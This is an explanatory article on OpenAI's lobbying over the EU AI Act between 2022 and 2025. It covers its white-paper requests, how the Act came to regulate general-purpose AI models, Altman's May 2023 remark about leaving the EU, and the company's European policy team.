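# OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act and its European policy leadership, 2022–2025

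## How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose AI

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began lobbying the European Union in 2022 over the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. It asked officials not to treat general-purpose systems, such as its language model GPT-3, as high-risk by default. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI might leave the EU, and in July 2025 it announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The part of the law that mattered most to OpenAI kept changing between 2021 and 2024, so judging whether its lobbying had any effect requires knowing what the text was at each stage.

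### A law organised by use

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. The Council's presidency passes to a new country every six months.

The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes four tiers. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk uses are legal but subject to most of the Act's substantive rules. Limited-risk uses carry transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. All other uses count as minimal risk and carry no specific duties.

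A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan.

The label means a lot of work for the provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the EU market. SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide* lists the core requirements in Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The provider must also have a quality-management system, put the product through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), and keep monitoring it after sale.

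Assigning an AI system to a risk category presumes that someone can state what the system is for. A CV-sorter has an intended use, which its provider declares, but a large language model can write a job advert, summarise a contract or rank applicants, depending on what the user asks. Gstrein and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI by definition has no specific purpose that would place it in a risk category.

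That left legislators with an awkward choice. They could exempt the model and put every duty on the companies that build products with it, even though those companies did not train it and may know little about how it works. Or they could treat the model as high-risk because somebody might use it for a high-risk purpose, and its developer would have to prepare for hiring, credit scoring and exam marking even if it had no customers in those fields.

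### The Council's drafts, 2021–2022

The Commission's original text had no provisions on general-purpose AI, according to a November 2023 account by the law firm Taylor Wessing. In the second half of 2021, the Slovenian presidency added a new Article 52a, which mostly excluded such systems from the Act. Duties would begin only when someone marketed or used a system for a specific application that the Act covered.

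France held the presidency in the first half of 2022, and its drafts of May and June reversed this. Certain obligations would apply to general-purpose AI if it *may* be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one. This test was very wide because almost any capable language model may be used to screen CVs, so a developer like OpenAI could owe duties without ever selling a hiring tool. The Czech presidency took over in July and, according to Taylor Wessing, went further by proposing that high-risk general-purpose AI meet all the obligations of high-risk systems. Officials received OpenAI's white paper on the draft Act that September.

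OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators.

### Parliament's foundation models and the autumn dispute

Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. A new Article 28b gave developers of these models duties regardless of risk category. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, said the aim was to cover the whole value chain. Developers who look for risks, test and document while building a model can catch a problem such as language bias before other companies put the model into their products.

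This avoided the earlier choice by attaching duties to the model itself, so nobody had to guess how it would eventually be used. Much of the later argument was about how many models those duties should cover and whether they should be binding at all.

The three institutions settle such questions in trilogues, closed negotiations on the final text. After the session of 24 October 2023, they seemed close to a tiered scheme, with Parliament giving up its demand for uniform rules on every foundation model. Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. It would have required all developers to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to assess systemic risks, register in a public database and accept audits. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful".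 The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act taking effect, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

The talks broke down on 9 November, when governments objected to any rules for foundation models at a meeting of a Council working group. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to regulate themselves through a code of conduct. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under this approach the Act would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it.

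The case for this was partly industrial. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France feared that strict rules would hold them back while they tried to catch up with much richer American and Chinese rivals. Another argument was that the Act regulates uses according to risk, so duties that attach to a model whatever its use do not fit its design. Opponents called such duties a "regulation within regulation".

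Critics answered that a code without penalties would bind nobody. Jascha Bareis added in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) that self-regulation would move the costs of compliance and liability from a few large developers to thousands of small firms and public agencies downstream. Voss said that even minimum standards would have to include transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for.

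Meyer linked the three governments' change of position to European companies, pointing to Berlin's support for Aleph Alpha and to Mistral's chief lobbyist, Cédric O, a former French digital minister. This is a journalist's interpretation of their motives, but Taylor Wessing and Bareis also blame pressure from domestic AI companies. Bareis is critical of American companies too, and accuses Meta and Alphabet of trying to weaken the same rules. Meyer, Taylor Wessing and Bareis do not name OpenAI as a source of the pressure.

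The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers, softened the duties and replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Computing power would initially be the measure of systemic risk, and codes of practice would help developers comply. Taylor Wessing noted that the text did not mention sanctions. Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council followed on 21 May, and the law entered into force on 1 August.

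### What the adopted Act requires

The final text distinguishes general-purpose AI (GPAI) models from the systems that companies build with them. A model qualifies if it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. For example, GPT-4 is a GPAI model and ChatGPT is a system.

Every provider of a GPAI model has the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

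- keep technical documentation, including on training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show compliance another way.

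Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four extra duties for these providers: evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing; assessing and mitigating systemic risks; monitoring, reporting and addressing serious incidents; and protecting the model against cyberattack.

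Nobody can measure a model's systemic risk directly, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A machine performing 10^18 of them every second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

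The threshold creates only a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it can contest the classification with evidence of what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, because better methods get more capability out of the same computation. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

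### One model, two products

A software firm could license a language model and build two products for HR departments, one that drafts job adverts and another that reads applications and rejects the weakest.

Annex III covers AI intended for recruitment or selection. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the uses it names are placing targeted job adverts, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. An applicant filter is plainly high-risk. Drafting an advert is not listed, but placing one is, so a company whose tool drafts adverts would have a problem if it added a feature that chose who sees them.

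The list is only illustrative, and a cautious lawyer might still ask whether drafting counts as recruitment. If it did, the firm could turn to Article 6(3), which exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision. The advert writer has a good claim to this exemption, but the filter has none because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High-risk AI systems*. The European Commission gives the example of a job-matching system that does not qualify for the exemption because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

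In both cases, the model's developer must comply with Article 53, and also with Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk. The software firm has the high-risk duties, but only for the filter. If the developer sold an applicant filter itself, it would have both sets of duties.

Under the French wording of 2022, a model's developer could have owed extra duties even if the only product anyone had built with the model wrote job adverts, because the model *may* be used to filter applicants. Under the plan that France, Germany and Italy backed in November 2023, the company would have had no binding duties as the model's developer, whether the model was used to write adverts or to filter applicants.

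### When the duties apply

The Act applies in stages, and the EU has since changed some of the dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates except the deadline for older models, which comes from WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
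| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

For a year, GPAI providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines since August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also enforces the transparency rules and the bans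 for systems whose provider made the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the high-risk dates but did not change the GPAI dates. The European Parliament and Council adopted it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start. Its recitals cite late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

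In December 2026 the rules for models, which were not in the original proposal, are enforceable, but the high-risk duties at the centre of that proposal are still a year away. If the software firm puts its applicant filter on the market before 2 December 2027, those duties will not apply until it significantly changes the design. If the filter is meant for public authorities, however, the firm has until 2 August 2030 to comply, even without such a change.

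## What OpenAI asked for in 2022 and what the law adopted

### The first meeting

Three OpenAI staff members first met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, the month France circulated its consolidated draft on general-purpose AI. TIME obtained the Commission's record of the meeting through a freedom-of-information request, and *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes from it. Officials wrote that OpenAI wanted them to clarify the risk framework and asked how it could help. They also recorded its concern that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk and that more systems would fall into that category by default.

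An anonymous Commission source with direct knowledge of the meeting told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI, like other large technology companies, feared "overregulation". According to the source, OpenAI's staff said they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them. They did not explicitly argue that OpenAI should therefore face lighter rules, or say what rules they would like. OpenAI's worry about the high-risk label is in the official record, but the rest is one person's account.

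### The white paper

In September 2022, OpenAI wrote a seven-page white paper on its preferences for Commission and Council officials. The paper responded mainly to the French draft of 15 June 2022 and an April 2022 report by the Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees.

OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself". People could use it for high-risk purposes, but OpenAI said it already controlled those uses. Customers' software sent requests through an API to GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could review who signed up and stop repeated abuse. It gave extra scrutiny to proposed applications in fields such as law, medicine and finance. It would not support using GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job, but it might support using it to suggest text for a job posting that a person would check.

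OpenAI's most consequential request concerned Article 4c of the French draft. Article 4c(1) exempted a provider from the duties on general-purpose systems if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. OpenAI believed that it qualified. But Article 4c(2) removed the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not investigating misuse. A company that did investigate could lose the exemption because of what it found.

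OpenAI proposed deleting Article 4c(2) and exempting any provider that did three things:

- explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions;
- periodically assessed how people might misuse the system;
- took reasonable measures to reduce those risks.

The strength of the argument about incentives depends on what "sufficient reasons" means. If regulators counted only what a company actually knew, companies would benefit from ignorance. If they counted what a competent developer ought to know, ignorance would bring no benefit, but hardly any developer of a large language model could have claimed the exemption. OpenAI had cause to worry under either reading. Its own wording had a different weakness. A provider that knew about continuing misuse would stay exempt as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable", and OpenAI did not suggest a standard for that.

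OpenAI also objected to a proposal in the committees' report to add to Annex III any system that generates text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or certain realistic audio and video of existing people. It said that GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E could both, in theory, produce such content, so the entry might make them high-risk regardless of how customers used them. It asked legislators to drop the entry and rely on the draft's Article 52, which already required disclosure of artificial content. It suggested that they could amend that article if it was too weak, and that providers could watermark their output or remain able to confirm that an item came from their system.

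OpenAI said it already barred customers from misleading people about AI content, prohibited images of specific individuals and had a way to verify DALL-E images. It gave no data to support its belief that these safeguards would ensure users knew what they were looking at.

OpenAI also wanted to update its systems quickly. The draft required a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects a system's compliance or its intended purpose. OpenAI typically released a product with tight restrictions and adjusted it as people used it. It feared that safety fixes would have to wait for an assessment, and gave the example of hate speech, which changes as new social movements appear. It asked to exempt safety changes that the provider did not reasonably expect to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If such harm later occurred or seemed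 likely, the provider would have to roll the change back and get a new assessment before reintroducing it.

In a footnote, OpenAI said it understood that, as mainly a general-purpose provider, it might not need conformity assessments unless it or its customers built high-risk applications. This makes the request look less urgent.

Finally, OpenAI wanted Annex III's entries for education and employment narrowed. At the time, they covered AI for assessing students and AI for recruitment, "notably for advertising vacancies". One OpenAI customer used GPT-3 to help people write and edit job descriptions, and OpenAI thought test writers could use it to draft exam questions. OpenAI argued that the drafters had neither use in mind, because a person would review and finish the text. It proposed limiting both entries to uses with a material impact on someone's employment or educational opportunities.

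OpenAI accepted that AI should count as high-risk if it makes hiring decisions or serves as a primary input to them. But its replacement wording covered systems "intended to make decisions" about a person's suitability, including by filtering applications, and did not mention primary inputs. The seller of a ranking tool could therefore have argued that the tool only advises a recruiter, who then decides.

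OpenAI expected new high-risk uses to emerge and agreed that the EU should be able to add them to Annex III quickly. It also welcomed a Czech proposal to let the Commission remove uses from the list.

### The ChatGPT demonstration and TIME's disclosure

On 31 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI demonstrated the product's safety features to European officials. According to the Commission's record, which Perrigo also obtained, a staff member told them that "learning by operating" was very important. OpenAI had defended the same practice of releasing a system and then adjusting it in its request on safety updates. It also told the officials that adjusting a model's instructions can make it refuse, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo notes that this does not always work, since researchers had already bypassed ChatGPT's filters with specially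 written prompts, known as jailbreaks.

TIME published the white paper in full on 20 June 2023, six days after Parliament voted on its version of the Act. Altman had spent the previous month touring world capitals and calling for global AI regulation. Perrigo contrasted those calls with the documents, and wrote that the lobbying "appears to have been a success" because what he called the final text included several of OpenAI's proposals.

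Perrigo showed the paper to two critics. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, said, "They got what they asked for." She thought OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI to hide a financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital-rights organisation Access Now, summarised the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to have them made a legal minimum.

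Leufer's complaint is a little unfair to the proposed replacement for Article 4c(2), under which a provider that skipped its misuse assessments would have lost the exemption. But the replacement set no standard for how thorough an assessment had to be, so companies would largely have decided for themselves whether theirs were good enough.

OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the paper, which described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft based on that experience. It said that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that OpenAI still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson added that the company supported Parliament's late introduction of foundation models as a separate category. In the statement TIME printed, OpenAI did not respond to the charge that it had weakened the law.

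### The requests beside the law

Perrigo's "final text" was Parliament's negotiating position. Parliament adopted it by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent the matter back to committee for talks with the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. In March 2024, Parliament adopted a new position that replaced it (European Parliament, 2024). OpenAI's requests therefore need to be compared with both texts.

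| OpenAI's request | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose providers that exclude high-risk uses, assess misuse and mitigate it | No such exemption; separate duties for foundation models | No such exemption; Article 53 duties for GPAI models and Article 55 duties for those with systemic risk |
| Keep human-seeming generated content out of Annex III and rely on transparency duties | Not in Annex III | Not in Annex III; Article 50 requires disclosure and marking |
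| Spare safety updates a new conformity assessment | No exemption for safety updates as such | No exemption for safety updates as such; changes planned in the initial assessment do not count as substantial |
| Limit the education and employment entries to uses that materially affect a person | Annex III uses are high-risk only if they pose a significant risk of harm | Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people |

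OpenAI avoided the default high-risk label but did not get the exemption it had drafted. A provider of general-purpose AI cannot avoid its Article 53 duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks, steps that OpenAI had proposed as conditions for an exemption.

A provision similar to Article 4c(1) survives in the European Commission's *Article 25*, which settles who is responsible when one company changes the purpose of another's system. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The original provider must cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 has no equivalent of the clause on suspected misuse that OpenAI disliked. But ruling out high-risk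 use benefits the original provider much less than it did under Article 4c(1), because it removes only this duty to cooperate and leaves the provider's GPAI duties in place.

OpenAI got the classification it wanted for generated content, but with firmer transparency duties than it had suggested. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* describes duties to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark synthetic content. OpenAI had presented watermarking and the ability to confirm an item's origin as two options, but Article 50(2) requires providers to mark output, including text, in a machine-readable format. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

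OpenAI's request on safety updates largely failed. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification, even one that makes it safer. The threshold is low, because Recital 128 covers any change that "may affect" compliance. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. That exemption was already in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, so OpenAI cannot have prompted it.

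The definition in Article 3(23) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. That exclusion could cover regular updates to a hate-speech filter, but hardly an urgent fix for a kind of abuse that nobody had expected, where a delay would do the most harm.

The closest match is on education and employment. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts an Annex III system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This is close to OpenAI's "material impact". To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

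- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and must register the system. OpenAI had not proposed either step. Legislators also narrowed "advertising vacancies" in Annex III to placing targeted job adverts, but they kept the broad phrase "recruitment or selection", which OpenAI had wanted to replace.

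The Commission has since indicated how it would treat cases like OpenAI's two examples. It was due to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, but released its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment only in May. In the draft's employment examples, a tool that only flags discriminatory wording in job adverts falls outside Annex III. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are "a primary input" to the decision. OpenAI had drawn the same line in the body of its white paper, but not in its proposed wording.

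Exam questions are less clear. In *Education and vocational training*, the European Commission exempts, as preparatory work, a tool that generates questions for educators to use when assessing whether a student is ready for a course. It also exempts a tool that checks a teacher's exam for errors, but partly because that tool does not change the exam's core content or difficulty, both of which are determined by software that writes the questions. OpenAI's test-writing example would probably qualify as preparatory, but OpenAI could not rely on human review alone because, as Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of Annex III under the draft guidelines.

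### Who else was asking

Chander's remark fits the requests on generated content and mostly fits those on education and employment. It is harder to say whether OpenAI caused those outcomes, because others with far more lobbying experience in Brussels were pressing legislators in the same direction.

Perrigo reported that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on large AI providers. They argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems. On 27 September 2022, the software industry association BSA (2022) and nine other associations went further than OpenAI in a joint statement, asking the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that including it would impose "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI and harm open-source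 development. About 15 associations made a similar request during the trilogues a year later, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

The American government also lobbied, commenting on the Czech presidency's September 2022 draft in a non-paper, an unofficial document that governments use to float positions. The *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* warned that applying the risk-management duties to every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", partly because suppliers may know little about what their customers do with a system.

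OpenAI argued from nearly the opposite premise. It said it could see what its customers were doing because they had to use its API, and it wanted the law to reward companies that monitored their customers' use. This was its most distinctive argument, and the Council did not accept it. The general approach the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, about three months after its officials received the white paper, still cancelled the exemption when a provider had sufficient reasons to expect misuse. Negotiators dropped Article 4c only later, when they settled on separate rules for GPAI models.

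The dates also weaken the claim that OpenAI influenced the high-risk exemption. Leufer told Perrigo that legislators had added an exemption that "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI" after the company raised its concerns in September 2022. But the non-paper quotes a similar test from the Council's draft of that month, which treated an Annex III system as high-risk only if its output was "not purely accessory". The U.S. Government also welcomed changes to a recital that would "further clarify" the phrase, which suggests that the test predated that draft. OpenAI may have helped to preserve the idea, but it probably did not introduce it.

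Civil-society groups did blame lobbying for the exemption, but they blamed the industry broadly. In AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), 118 organisations accused "Big Tech and other industry players" of getting a major loophole into the classification rules.

OpenAI's influence on the entry for generated content is harder to rule out. OpenAI asked legislators to drop a specific proposal and they did, and neither BSA's announcement nor the American non-paper mentions that proposal. But the proposal came from Parliament's committees, and Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent the white paper to officials at the Commission and the Council. OpenAI's argument would have had to reach the committees some other way to influence them.

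## Altman's remark about leaving the EU and the European policy team

### The week of 24 May 2023

In May 2023, Altman publicly raised the main complaint from OpenAI's private 2022 requests while touring Europe to meet leading politicians in France, Spain, Poland, Germany and the United Kingdom. On 24 May, he told an audience at University College London that he wanted regulation to be "something between the traditional European approach and the traditional U.S. approach".

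Altman was blunter off stage. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act's wording but said OpenAI would try to comply. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," Altman said, adding that "there are technical limits to what's possible". He also called the law "not inherently flawed" and said the subtle details mattered.

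Perrigo explained that Altman objected to the Act's wording at the time because it might have classified large models such as GPT-4 as high-risk. OpenAI had made the same complaint in its white paper eight months earlier.

Altman also told Reuters (2023) that the draft at the time "would be over-regulating", but that "we have heard it's going to get pulled back". One change he suggested was a different definition of general-purpose AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023).

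Altman said he had met EU regulators during the tour, but he did not go to Brussels. Two sources told Reuters that he had cancelled a planned visit, and OpenAI did not respond to the agency's questions about it. The follow-up story, published by ThePrint as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash*, quoted members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act. Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the drafting, said, "I don't see any dilution happening anytime soon," and invited Altman to put his concerns to Parliament. Kim van Sparrentak said she and her colleagues "shouldn't let ourselves be blackmailed by American companies". Sergey Lagodinsky thought Altman might be pressing his case with individual governments. Lagodinsky expected some amendments but doubted they would change the law's direction.

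DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, said the rules protected citizens and that "this cannot be bargained". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was more conciliatory, saying he was optimistic that "reason will prevail" and that the final Act would be an acceptable compromise.

Altman and the lawmakers were partly arguing about different drafts. Altman's complaint about the high-risk label fit the Council's December 2022 text better, because that text could still impose high-risk requirements on general-purpose systems. Parliament's draft, which its members had agreed on earlier in May, instead set separate requirements for foundation models. Tudorache defended the newest of these, which would make companies disclose copyrighted training material, and said he saw no reason for any company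 to "shy away from transparency".

On Friday 26 May, two days after the London event and with the draft AI Act unchanged, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

### A threat or a condition

Reuters first reported that OpenAI might consider leaving the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Its follow-up said that Altman had threatened to leave if the EU "overregulated". Only the first wording describes a forced exit, because a company can still obey a law it thinks goes too far.

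Altman's words in London support the milder version, since he said that OpenAI would try to comply and would leave if it could not. The Decoder thought that people could take this as a threat but that he was "just stating the obvious". It also thought that OpenAI never intended to leave more than 500 million customers to Google. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Reuters that an exit was unlikely because the EU market was too important.

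OpenAI was unlikely to leave, but Altman's remark could still have been a threat, because people make threats they do not expect to carry out. He spoke while the text could still be changed, during a tour on which he was meeting heads of government whose ministers would negotiate it. He said that he expected the EU to retreat and suggested how it could. In his published remarks, he did not identify a requirement that OpenAI was technically unable to meet. The copyright rule does not seem to be such a requirement, since OpenAI had withheld information about GPT-4's training data for competitive reasons rather than because it could not supply it.

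Altman's remark was probably a conditional warning that also served as lobbying. There is no evidence that OpenAI was preparing to withdraw. His tweet of 26 May that OpenAI had no plans to leave is compatible with what he said that Wednesday, although DW called it a U-turn. He did not say in the tweet what OpenAI would do if it could not comply.

The remark attracted more attention because Altman had asked the US Senate on 16 May for a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". For the companies it covered, his proposal would have been stricter in one respect than the EU's high-risk rules, which require a conformity assessment but generally no licence from a regulator.

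The two positions are compatible if Altman's concern was which systems the rules cover. He wanted strict rules for the most capable systems, while the wording he criticised could have covered a general-purpose system because of how someone might use it. He made a similar distinction in Munich that week, saying that regulators should usually wait and see but AI was an area "where we should be proactive". A sceptic would reply that the American licence was only an idea, whereas the EU bill could become law within months, and that Altman objected to the one that was about to impose burdens on OpenAI.

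### OpenAI in the negotiations of late 2023

Much less is on record about what OpenAI did that autumn, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Altman said he had met the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, on 25 May, and Reuters listed the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, among the leaders on his schedule. Those meetings took place about half a year before the dispute and do not show what OpenAI wanted from it.

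In *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, published on a day of trilogue talks in December, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made the stronger claim that "Big Tech's intense lobbying" was to blame for the three governments' change of position. The group also said that the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had all travelled to Europe to meet policymakers, including members of the Commission and heads of state. That sentence names no commissioner and gives no dates, so it is not evidence that Altman met Breton about the Act, or that he met anyone while the three governments were blocking the rules.

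The group also calculated that 86% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. This suggests that companies had far better access than everyone else, but the figure covers the whole industry and does not show how many of the meetings were with OpenAI. Like other accounts of the dispute, the group's statement cites pressure from the French company Mistral, which had opened a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer.

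OpenAI unintentionally affected the debate when its board dismissed Altman on 17 November, about a week after the talks broke down. The board reinstated him days later. *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023), a Reuters story published by Fortune, reported that lawmakers and experts saw the dismissal as a reason for strict rules. "We cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders," one of them said.

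This was a decent, if slightly opportunistic, argument against the code of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted. A company's commitments do not lapse when its chief executive leaves, but without penalties for breaking them, a new chief executive can drop them with little consequence. The events at OpenAI showed how suddenly the leadership of an AI company could change. The December deal included binding duties for model developers.

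### The team under Sandro Gianella

OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles relations with governments and includes European policy, had three members at the start of 2023, when Parliament was writing its position. By mid-2024 the team had 35 members, and OpenAI hoped to expand it to 50 by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure*, which cites the Financial Times.

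Sandro Gianella joined OpenAI in mid-2023, after both the white paper and Altman's remark, to run policy and partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia. A conference biography, AIDAQ's *Sandro Gianella*, says that he had built and led the public policy team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the payments company Stripe, and had worked on technology regulation at Google. His team at OpenAI discussed the AI Act with governments and also looked for ways to work with them.

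Gianella described his job in the German parliament's lobby register. The first entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), defines it as representing OpenAI's interests to governments and regulators, and lists one legislative subject, the AI Act and its implementation in Germany. Later entries state the aim only broadly, as "innovative and competitive" AI regulation in Germany and Europe. Gianella also took part in public discussion of the rules, and AIDAQ listed him for a panel on the Code of Practice and systemic risk.

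By September 2023 OpenAI had opened an office in London and was planning another in Dublin. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023) interpreted the Dublin plan as a change of approach after the spring. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had a practical reason to want an established base in the EU. The location of a company's European headquarters determines which data protection authority is in charge of it, and a company without one can face each national authority separately. Italy's authority had shut down ChatGPT in the country that March until OpenAI introduced new privacy measures. Fortune described the Irish authority as generally friendly to large technology companies, although Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Dublin would not be the European headquarters.

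Olga Nowicka was OpenAI's EU policy and partnerships lead in Brussels by 2024. Nowicka had earlier worked on AI, data, sustainability and lawful access (the authorities' access to data) at Microsoft and Workday, according to ZEW's *Bio of Olga Nowicka*.

Julie Lavet, OpenAI's first employee in Paris, was responsible for relations with the member states. OpenAI's *Pioneering AI in Europe* (2025) records the opening of the Paris office on 14 November 2024. At the opening, Lavet said that she had worked extensively in government and that OpenAI wanted to work with governments, civil society and industry on global standards for safe AI. France's secretary of state for AI, Clara Chappaz, welcomed the company but said that each player had to respect the same rules.

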